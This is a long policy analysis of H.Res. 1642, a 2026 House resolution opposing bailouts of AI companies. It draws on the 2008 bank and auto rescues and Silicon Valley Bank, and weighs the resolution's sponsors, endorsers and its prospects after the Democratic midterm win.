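Suppose that after an AI crash, letting a group of lenders fail would cost the economy $150 billion, while rescuing them would cost $50 billion. Before the crash, officials do best by promising no rescue, because lenders who believe the promise will avoid the bad loans, and neither cost will arise. After the crash, keeping the promise costs $100 billion more than breaking it. Lenders can work this out in advance, so they will discount the promise unless something else would deter or prevent officials from breaking it.

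A statute that removes the rescue power does this most directly, while a recorded vote does it more weakly, by embarrassing members who later change their minds. The government can also reduce the damage from letting firms fail, so the aid that Bolt's case leaves out would support it. If unemployment benefits and a workable resolution process cut the cost of failure from $150 billion to $80 billion, including the cost of the aid, a rescue would save only $30 billion, and officials would find it easier to refuse.

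In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, favors acting before a crisis for a similar reason. He wants Congress to rule out a bailout, but he also wants regulators to reduce risk and debt now, including at regional banks and pension funds.

A promise not to rescue firms is hardest to keep when many are in trouble together. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole explained how this affects firms' behavior beforehand. Some forms of help, such as cutting interest rates, reach the whole market and cost a lot however many firms need them, so governments use them only when many firms are in trouble. Suppose such a measure costs $60 billion and each failure does $10 billion of harm. The government will let one firm fail, but if ten fail together, the harm is $100 billion and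 it will step in. Each firm is therefore safer making the same bet as its rivals, as AI companies and their lenders mostly are.

### Bear Stearns, Lehman, AIG and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2008 officials rescued one investment bank, refused to rescue another and then rescued an insurer, all within about six months.

| Firm | What the government did | Shareholders | Lenders and depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
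| Bear Stearns, March 2008 | The Fed lent about $29 billion so that JPMorgan would buy it | Got about $10 a share, down from a peak of about $170 | Lenders repaid in full |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Let it go bankrupt | Lost everything | Lenders took heavy losses |
| AIG, September 2008 | The Fed offered an $85 billion loan, which later grew | Kept about a fifth of the company at first | Lenders repaid in full |
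| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | The FDIC closed it and protected all deposits | Lost everything | Depositors repaid in full, bondholders took losses |

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had insisted that no public money would go into a deal for Lehman, which filed for bankruptcy on September 15 with more than $600 billion of debt. The Fed announced the AIG loan the next day. AIG had sold banks around the world protection against losses on mortgage securities, so its failure could have spread those losses widely.

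Paulson and Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, later said that the Fed had no legal power to save Lehman because the firm didn't have enough good collateral. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), the economist Laurence Ball concluded that Lehman did have enough, and that opposition to another bailout influenced the decision not to rescue it. If he is right, political pressure can stop a rescue, which is encouraging for the resolution's sponsors. But the panic that followed Lehman's collapse led to much larger rescues.

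The closest test of what H.Res. 1642 might achieve is the House's own handling of TARP. On September 29, 2008, the House rejected the bill that would create TARP by 228 to 205, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent that day. On October 3 it passed a revised version by 263 to 171, after more than 50 members changed their votes. Fear was not the only reason they switched, since the new version added incentives including tax breaks and higher deposit insurance limits. Still, the House abandoned a binding refusal within four days, and it could more easily abandon a nonbinding resolution passed years before a crash.

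Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023. On Sunday morning Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said on television that the government would not bail out the bank's owners. That evening she and the bank regulators announced that all depositors could withdraw all their money, although insurance covered less than a tenth of the deposits by value. The government did not bail out the owners, but customers with millions of dollars in one bank learned that they could safely ignore how it was run. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, blames the rescue on pressure from "a loud chorus of venture capitalists and tech magnates." Many of their companies kept their money at the bank. The same people could ask for help after an AI crash.

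Politicians who break a promise can lose their jobs. The Revolving Door Project cites a 2010 analysis by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who found that voters punished Democratic incumbents for supporting the release of the second half of the TARP money. The effect of that vote is hard to separate from everything else that hurt Democrats in 2010. If voters did punish them for it, the punishment came too late to stop the bailout, which passed because enough members judged that a collapse would be worse.

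### What binding reforms did to banks' borrowing costs

Reforms with legal force seem to have changed expectations more than promises did. Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu measured this in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025) using the price of insurance against default by the largest American banks. That price shows how much investors fear losing money, which depends on both how likely a bank is to become insolvent and whether the government would then save its lenders. The economists therefore had to separate the two.

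They estimated how close each bank was to insolvency from the market value of its assets, how much that value tended to move, and the bank's debts. Then they compared borrowing costs before and after Lehman's failure for banks equally close to insolvency, using data on other companies to adjust for changes in what investors charged for default risk in general. After Lehman, the largest banks paid roughly twice as much to borrow at a given risk of insolvency. The economists concluded that investors now thought a bailout was much less likely.

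A bank's borrowing cost partly reflects how likely its lenders think a rescue is. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of insolvency each year, and its lenders would lose half their money without a rescue. If they expected no rescue, they would need an extra 1 percent a year in interest to break even. If they think a rescue is 60 percent likely, they need only 0.4 percent. If that premium doubles to 0.8 percent while the bank's risk stays the same, the perceived chance of rescue has fallen to 20 percent. But a doubling alone doesn't show how likely lenders think a rescue is, because a fall from 80 to 60 percent would also double the premium.

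The result also depends on measuring insolvency risk correctly. Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers argued in 2016 that market prices showed large banks were no safer than before the crisis, partly because their businesses had lost value. If the banks were riskier than Berndt, Duffie and Zhu estimated, some of the increase in borrowing costs reflects that risk rather than lower expectations of a bailout.

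Even a partial effect supports Bolt's claim that lenders respond to the chance of a rescue. It offers less support for the resolution, because Congress had already limited the Fed's emergency lending, created a process for closing large financial firms and made big banks plan for their own failure. Regulators also required the largest banks to issue long-term debt that would absorb losses first. Investors could see how a bank might fail without a bailout. H.Res. 1642 would endorse some of these measures but add no new ones.

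### Whether AI investors expect a rescue

The bank study would be difficult to repeat for AI developers because OpenAI is private and its rivals have short borrowing histories. The available evidence is mostly about what companies would gain if investors expected help. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that OpenAI mainly wants to seem too important to fail, not to be bailed out. That impression reassures people who finance data centers and makes officials nervous about withdrawing support from the industry.

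On this view, Friar's remark about a federal backstop in November 2025 was a damaging mistake, because it led the White House to rule out a bailout that investors could previously have quietly hoped for. According to Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*, Sacks's denial unsettled investors further. If so, some of them had presumably been counting on help, and a pledge from the right person can change expectations. But investors were already worried about a bubble that week, so it is hard to say how much the denial mattered.

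A year later, President Trump gave them a reason to expect the opposite when he intervened in November 2026 to get Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that critics saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders responded that if AI companies fail, "Big Tech oligarchs must bail them out, not taxpayers." Horowitz cites the episode as proof of how entangled the government has become with the industry.

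It gave investors some evidence of how the president might react to a crash, although it was not a bailout in the usual sense, because Nvidia was not failing and received no public money. Schiff writes that the AI sector lost $500 billion in value in the first six days of the Nvidia scandal. Trump's willingness to act probably raised hopes of a rescue more than the resolution had lowered them, since presidents can directly influence several rescue powers and House members cannot.

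His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has shrugged off the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom, Ruberry (2026) reports in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*. A secretary who sees no systemic risk has no reason to approve emergency lending. But Schiff recalls that before 2008 the Treasury secretary and the Fed's chair said problems with subprime mortgages were contained, then asked Congress for a bailout when they proved wrong. Bessent's confidence now is therefore weak evidence of what he or a successor would do in a panic.

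### The General Motors and Chrysler rescues

Bolt's main historical example is more complicated than he suggests. Both companies were close to collapse in the financial crisis, when car sales fell by nearly 40 percent, according to *America 250* (2026), a history feature by the Detroit radio station WJR. In December 2008, after a rescue bill failed in the Senate, President George W. Bush used TARP money to lend them $17.4 billion.

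The Obama administration rejected both companies' recovery plans in March 2009 and forced out General Motors' chief executive. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on April 30 and General Motors on June 1. Over about six weeks, each sold its better assets to a new company and left many of its debts behind. The government provided the money to keep them running because private lenders would not, and it became the largest shareholder of the new General Motors.

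The government put about $80 billion into rescuing General Motors, Chrysler and their finance arms, and taxpayers lost $12 billion. The carmakers' investors lost much more than lenders to Bear Stearns or AIG had. General Motors' old shareholders got essentially nothing, and bondholders owed $27 billion got a tenth of the new company plus rights to buy more. Chrysler's secured lenders got 29 cents on the dollar. Lenders to AI companies would not conclude from these rescues that the government will repay them.

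The better conservative objection is that the Chrysler rescue favored the union over secured lenders. A health fund for retired union members had only an unsecured claim but received 55 percent of the new Chrysler, while the secured lenders took a 71 percent loss. James Sherk and Todd Zywicki argued in a 2012 paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that favorable treatment of the union accounted for the taxpayers' losses. Supporters of the rescue reply that the new company needed its workers, and that the lenders got more than they would have in a liquidation.

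The benefit of the rescue depends on what would have happened without it. The Center for Automotive Research, which has ties to the industry, estimated in 2013 that a shutdown of General Motors alone would have eliminated 1.2 million American jobs in 2009, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. If that is right, taxpayers paid about $10,000 per job. If other carmakers would have bought the factories and only a tenth as many jobs would have been lost, taxpayers paid about $100,000 per job. Private money was so scarce in early 2009 that a quick sale to other carmakers seems unlikely, but 1.2 million is close to a worst case.

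Bolt's claim about competitiveness has weaker support. General Motors' share of the American market did fall, from about 22 percent in 2008 to about 17 percent ten years later. But it had been losing share for decades before the rescue, and the new company was profitable by 2010, so the decline is little evidence of the bailout's effect.

If an AI company were in the automakers' position, the resolution would oppose most of what the government did for them. The loans of December 2008 were meant to keep the companies out of bankruptcy, which Casar and Waters reject. The money that General Motors received during its bankruptcy is harder to judge. A defender could point out that a judge approved the sale and investors took large losses, much as clause 2(A) calls for. But 2(A) specifies "ordinary bankruptcy", and a case in which the Treasury is the lender and the main buyer is far from ordinary.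 Clause 1(A) also opposes "any measure to rescue" an insolvent AI firm, with no exception for firms already in bankruptcy court.

An exception for some federal loans would have been sensible, because in a panic a company in Chapter 11 may find no private lender to keep it running. The House could accept a federal loan in that situation if shareholders and existing lenders took their losses first and taxpayers were repaid before them. The loan could still waste money on a company with no future, but it would not reward the people who had financed the company.

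### The case for keeping a rescue available

Leicht expects an AI rescue to be harder to sell than the carmakers' was, because OpenAI has few employees and most of them work in California, which is not a swing state. He thinks the closer precedent is Lockheed, a military aircraft maker that Congress saved for its strategic value in 1971 by guaranteeing $250 million of loans to it. The bill passed by three votes in the House and one in the Senate.

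The strategic argument is easy to stretch. *Michigan Mayor Says No Auto Bailout Will Mean Depression* (Detrick, 2008) reports that the mayor of Lansing, Michigan, said letting the carmakers fail would hurt national security. Friar has made a similar case for AI, calling it "almost a national strategic asset" and mentioning competition with China. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, quotes her remarks in *if you thought the 2008 bank bailout* and takes them as preparation for a bailout.

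Friar's claim about AI is reasonable, but a strategic asset can outlive the company that owns it. Leicht points out that other companies could use OpenAI's data centers and hire its engineers, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert. He also thinks a crash would undermine the case for a rescue, because people would ask why something so important had failed to earn what its makers promised. He still supports public help with the risks of building AI infrastructure, as long as it serves the whole industry and not one company's business plan.

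The most ambitious rescue proposal would give investors nothing. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if they fail and run their research as national laboratories. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) The government would manage the data centers like public utilities, pay researchers on civil service terms and refuse golden parachutes for executives and investors. Schneier and Sanders consider the companies "too valuable to let die", regardless of their market value.

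This would create little moral hazard if the government paid no more than the assets would fetch from other buyers. If it paid more, the extra money would go to the companies' creditors and the takeover would become a bailout. The House would probably oppose the takeover in either case under clause 1(A), which does not distinguish between saving a laboratory and saving its investors. Anthropic's large cash holdings and growing revenue make its failure look less likely than it may have seemed to Schneier and Sanders in August.

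Financial stability is a stronger reason to keep some rescue powers. Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the response in 2008, argued in *Firefighting* (2019) that Congress had since taken away too many emergency tools. They have an interest in defending what they did, but the experience with Lehman and AIG supports their argument. However, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, said of companies like OpenAI, "they're not banks. They're not too big to fail," according to TechStory.

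Not all security experts who fear a crash ask for a rescue, either. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) warns that China is unusually well placed to endure a crash and could gain from it, while American AI companies might turn to military contracts to survive. In War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025), Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council cites an estimate by the economist Gita Gopinath that a crash could destroy $20 trillion of American household wealth. Chipmakers with unsold stock would then press the government to let them sell to China, and Washington might trade away support for Taiwan for economic help.

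His remedies would cost far less than a bailout. He wants Congress to give American buyers priority for advanced chips and to require congressional approval for any large loosening of export controls. Both could protect the American lead in AI even if some of today's developers went bankrupt.

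## Sponsors, supporters and the path to a vote

No Republican signed the resolution when Casar and Waters introduced it, although Bolt, writing on Townhall, urged the party to embrace the idea. The other 11 original backers are also Democrats: André Carson of Indiana, Danny Davis, Jesús "Chuy" García, Delia Ramirez and Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, Pramila Jayapal of Washington, Analilia Mejia of New Jersey, Brad Sherman of California and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan. By early December, there was no sign that anyone from either party had joined them.

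The 13 sponsors made up about 6 percent of the 214 Democrats who held House seats before the November elections, a count given in Xinhua's *Democrats projected to win U.S. Congress in midterm elections* (2026). They introduced the resolution five days before the election, when most members were busy campaigning, so the short list doesn't show that the rest of the party is opposed. At least three of the 13 will leave the House in January, because Davis, García and Schakowsky did not run for reelection.

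### Casar's other AI proposals

The resolution is one of several AI proposals that Casar promoted in 2026. In August he introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act with Foushee and Sara Jacobs of California. It would tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs. Common Dreams lists a large public employees' union among the bill's supporters, along with Demand Progress Action, which also endorsed the resolution. According to Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026), Casar was also pitching a ban that month on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything.

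The tax and the ban are meant for a future where AI works very well, while the resolution is meant for one where AI companies can't pay their debts. The three are compatible, since a technology can put people out of work while the companies that built it go bankrupt, but a member could easily support one and think another pointless.

Casar also wants to stop federal agencies from buying people's personal data from brokers, and to block the renewal of some warrantless surveillance powers unless Congress reforms them. He told Semafor that limits on data purchases could attract Republicans, and progressives and hard-line conservatives have worked together on surveillance before. A vote against bailouts might appeal to some of those conservatives, though the resolution's support for more federal spending makes that less likely.

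Democrats are also divided over AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described progressives as setting themselves apart from the party's centrists by openly challenging data centers and AI-linked political money. Casar has urged Democrats to refuse help from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that favors the AI industry and entered 2026 with $70 million. Common Dreams reports that the super PAC endorsed Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat on the Financial Services Committee, and spent more than $1 million supporting him. Nothing suggests that Torres opposes the resolution, but Democrats who benefit from the industry's money have a reason to hope it never comes to a vote.

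### The endorsing groups

The Congressional Progressive Caucus names 13 organizations that endorsed the resolution.

| Type | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Labor | American Federation of Teachers, Jobs With Justice |
| Consumer finance and financial regulation | Americans for Financial Reform, Center for Responsible Lending |
| Antimonopoly | American Economic Liberties Project |
| Investors | Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, Investor Alliance for Human Rights |
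| Retirement | Social Security Works |
| AI risk | Future of Life Institute |
| Political advocacy | Demand Progress Action, Guardrails Action, Indivisible, P Street |

Most of these groups would probably have supported a resolution against bailing out any large industry. The Future of Life Institute is the exception, because it works mainly on extreme risks from advanced AI. In October 2025 it organized a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute may have signed in support of the resolution because a bailout would help fund companies whose progress it wants to restrain.

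The investor groups' support is also surprising, since investors would lose money if the government refused a rescue. Their two endorsements are not independent, because the Investor Alliance is an initiative of the Interfaith Center, a coalition that presses companies on social and environmental issues. Members of the teachers' union have interests on both sides. Their state pension funds own technology shares, and a crash would cut the tax revenue that pays their salaries.

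Morgan Harper of the American Economic Liberties Project said the AI boom was already costing Americans money by raising their power bills and making the stock market depend on a few companies. She said a bailout would make them pay twice. Her point about power bills is fair in regions where data centers have raised them. Her point about the stock market is weaker, because dependence on a few companies exposes savers to a future loss but has made many savers richer so far.

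Maya Jenkins of Americans for Financial Reform put more emphasis on the aid. She said the resolution would oppose bailouts, hold executives to account and help protect people's economic security from "the bubble's blast radius". She expects a fairer and more stable economy after the crash, but that depends on new laws, which a House resolution can't create.

Dean Baker's support is conditional. The sponsors reject bailouts, whereas he wants any bailout to serve the country as a whole rather than "the billionaire AI boys". He seems to expect some rescue and to be more concerned about its terms. His employer, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, is not among the 13 endorsing groups.

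### Which committee has it

After a member introduces a resolution, the House parliamentarian, acting for the Speaker, refers it to one or more committees. The Congressional Record, which GovInfo publishes, lists these referrals, but a search found no entry for H.Res. 1642, so the committee or committees remain unconfirmed. Casar left the committee name blank in the published draft, and Manríquez, who had the introduced version, does not name one.

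The blank has no significance. House Financial Services Committee Democrats posted an early draft of H.Res. 1007, the resolution on AI in finance and housing, with the same blank.

The Financial Services Committee is the obvious choice for referral, since it oversees the Fed, the FDIC and much of what the Treasury does. But the resolution also deals with bankruptcy and criminal penalties, which belong to the Judiciary Committee, and with unemployment insurance, which belongs to Ways and Means. Food aid would bring in the Agriculture Committee. AI measures are often referred to more than one committee. In June, a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers went to both Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

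When a measure is referred to several committees, any of them can delay it, but the Speaker can set a deadline for each. The number of committees therefore matters much less if the Speaker wants a vote.

### How H.Res. 1007 got stuck

H.Res. 1007 shows how far a resolution can get with almost no opposition. Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, and Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on January 16, 2026. By March, it had one more sponsor from each party (Steil and Lynch, 2026, *H. RES. 1007*).

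The Financial Services Committee received it the same day and took it up six days later. Members amended it and voted 54 to 0 to send it to the full House with a recommendation. The committee filed its written report eight weeks later, on March 19, and the resolution went onto the House Calendar, the list of measures waiting for floor time. LegiList's *HRES 1007* (2026) shows no further action as of June.

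The Financial Services Committee's unanimous vote for H.Res. 1007 is less impressive than it sounds, because the resolution asks the House to support a leading role for that same committee in AI policy. Casar and Waters are asking members to take sides on a much more divisive question, so they can't expect a 54 to 0 vote. If a unanimous committee vote didn't get H.Res. 1007 to the floor within months, a narrow one would be unlikely to get H.Res. 1642 there without help from the majority's leaders.

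Those leaders have two main ways to hold a vote:

- **Suspension of the rules.** The House debates the measure for up to 40 minutes, allows no amendments from the floor and needs a two-thirds majority to pass it. If all 435 members vote, that is 290. Leaders usually keep this for measures with broad support.
- **A special rule.** The Rules Committee, which the majority party controls, writes terms for the debate. The House adopts those terms by majority vote and can then pass the resolution by majority vote, which takes 218 if everyone votes.

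A special rule can also bring up a resolution that no committee has reported. Members can use a discharge petition to force a vote without their leaders' support, but they must first give the committee 30 legislative days to act, and the petition needs 218 signatures. They can force quick votes on some resolutions, such as censures, but a statement of opinion about economic policy doesn't qualify.

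### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, according to Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) and ABC News' *Democrats projected to take Congress in blue wave* (2026). They will take over in January. Republicans had held the House by 218 seats to 214 and the Senate by 53 to 47. Xinhua cited an NBC projection that Democrats could win more than 250 House seats.

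With 250 seats, Democrats could pass the resolution under a special rule even if 32 of them voted against it. Passing it under suspension of the rules would take all 250 Democrats and 40 Republicans. One way to win those Republicans would be to drop the job programs and the penalties for legal risk-taking in committee and keep the refusal to bail out AI companies, though many of the endorsing groups would like that version less.

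Casar wants a floor vote early in the new Congress, or sooner if an opportunity arises, according to Luckey. His first condition, a Democratic House, has been met. Solender (2026) reports in *Jeffries creates a kitchen Cabinet of close allies* that Hakeem Jeffries of New York is to lead the new majority. Whether Casar gets his vote will depend largely on Jeffries. Semafor found great interest in AI regulation among House Democrats, but the resolution will compete for floor time with other efforts, including a bipartisan draft bill and proposals expected from a Democratic-led commission.

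A symbolic vote might suit the new majority well. American Banker's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that Democrats will concentrate on oversight, because they will struggle to pass bills without enough votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto. A House resolution can't be filibustered or vetoed. A vote would also make Republicans choose between the free-market position and a president who has considered public stakes in AI companies.

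### Whether Waters will chair Financial Services

Manríquez wrote two days after the election that Waters was in line to chair the committee. She probably will chair it, but the matter was still undecided a month later. Political Wire's *Maxine Waters Pushes to Keep Her Post* (2026) quotes a December 5 New York Times report that Waters, who is 88, was asking Democrats to let her lead the committee for "two final years".

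Waters's declared opponent is Sean Casten of Illinois, 54, who founded a clean-energy company. An industry consultant predicted in Roll Call's *‘Tough road’ seen for Waters’ rivals at Financial Services* (2026) that she would be hard to beat. The Congressional Black Caucus and most of the committee's Democrats, including Sherman and Torres, back her. Casten has raised more money for the party, which could help him with the Steering and Policy Committee, the Democratic panel that votes on committee posts. *Jeffries neutral in Financial Services Committee clash* (Wu and Mueller, 2026) reported that party leaders were staying neutral in October. American Banker reported on November 20 that lobbyists still considered Casten the underdog.

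The contest matters to the resolution because the chair decides what the committee takes up. As chair, Waters could schedule it in her first weeks. Casten was not among the original backers, and a person familiar with his thinking told Roll Call that he would focus on how climate change affects finance. But Waters also has many other plans. She told American Banker that oversight was the committee's top mission and that she was very interested in "private equity, AI and asset managers". The public could learn more about who has lent to AI companies from hearings on those subjects than from a vote on the resolution.

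### Starting again in January

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and H.Res. 1642 expires with it. Republicans control the floor until then, and there is almost no time left for a discharge petition, so an earlier vote is very unlikely. For the new Congress to vote on it, Casar or another member will have to reintroduce the text. It will get a new number and referral, and every cosponsor will have to sign on again.

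Starting over lets the sponsors recruit from a much larger group of Democrats, including newly elected members who have never had to take a position on bailouts. They can also correct the text by specifying, in a sentence or two, which test of insolvency they mean and whether it applies to banks, so that members know what they are voting for.

### What a binding version would need

Manríquez argues that a Democratic Senate and a Financial Services chair who helped write the resolution would make binding limits on the Fed and the Treasury "a live question for the first time," but earlier Republican Houses passed bills to restrict emergency lending. Supporters are also still far short of the votes they need. The table assumes that every member votes.

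| Measure | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| House resolution under a special rule | 218 | None | None |
| House resolution under suspension | 290 | None | None |
| Statute with the president's signature | 218 | Usually 60 to end debate, then a majority | Must sign |
| Statute over a veto | 290 | 67 | None |

Early counts gave Democrats 53 or 54 Senate seats, and one forecast went as high as 56, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win Control of House and Senate in Midterm Rout of Republicans* (2026). With 56 seats, they would need four Republican votes to end debate and 11 to override a veto.

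President Trump would have a reason to veto such a law, since it would limit a fund his Treasury used for Argentina in 2025. But a veto would be awkward to defend because his adviser promised there would be no federal bailout for AI.

Congress could make the limits harder to veto by putting them in a spending bill that the government needs. It did this in 1995, after the Clinton administration used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to help rescue Mexico. Those restrictions were temporary, but they were still in force when Thailand's currency collapsed in 1997 and were one reason the United States contributed no money of its own to Thailand's rescue. The episode is better evidence that Congress can restrain a Treasury secretary than any pledge is.

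Whether Congress could stop a bailout depends as much on how the limit is written as on how many members support it. If a law let the Treasury rescue an AI lender unless Congress objected, the president could veto the objection, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop the rescue. If the law instead required Congress to approve a rescue, either chamber could stop it by doing nothing. Congress can't give the House alone a veto over rescues, because the Supreme Court ruled in INS v. Chadha (1983) that one chamber cannot overturn executive decisions.

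Requiring approval from Congress could cause serious harm in a panic, when a few days' delay may cost more than the rescue. Congress could reduce that danger by letting officials lend for, say, 30 days while it decides. The lending would then end automatically unless both chambers voted to continue it.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to single out AI, as they did with money-market funds after 2008. The term "artificial intelligence-related" is much harder to define than "money-market fund," and Congress suspended its ban on rescuing those funds in the next crisis. A limit on rescues of any company would avoid having to define the term, though more industries would lobby against it.

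Elizabeth Warren tried the broader approach in 2015, when she and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Bailout Prevention Act. It would have required the Fed to charge emergency borrowers at least five percentage points more than the Treasury pays to borrow. The bill did not pass, but Warren is now next in line to lead the Senate Banking Committee, according to American Banker.

It is not clear that anyone has introduced a bill specifically aimed at AI bailouts, and Manríquez names none. Schiff has called on Congress to rule out a bailout. The AI Bubble Transparency Act, from Warren and Richard Blumenthal, would collect information about who is exposed to AI debt but would not take any rescue powers away from the Fed or the Treasury.
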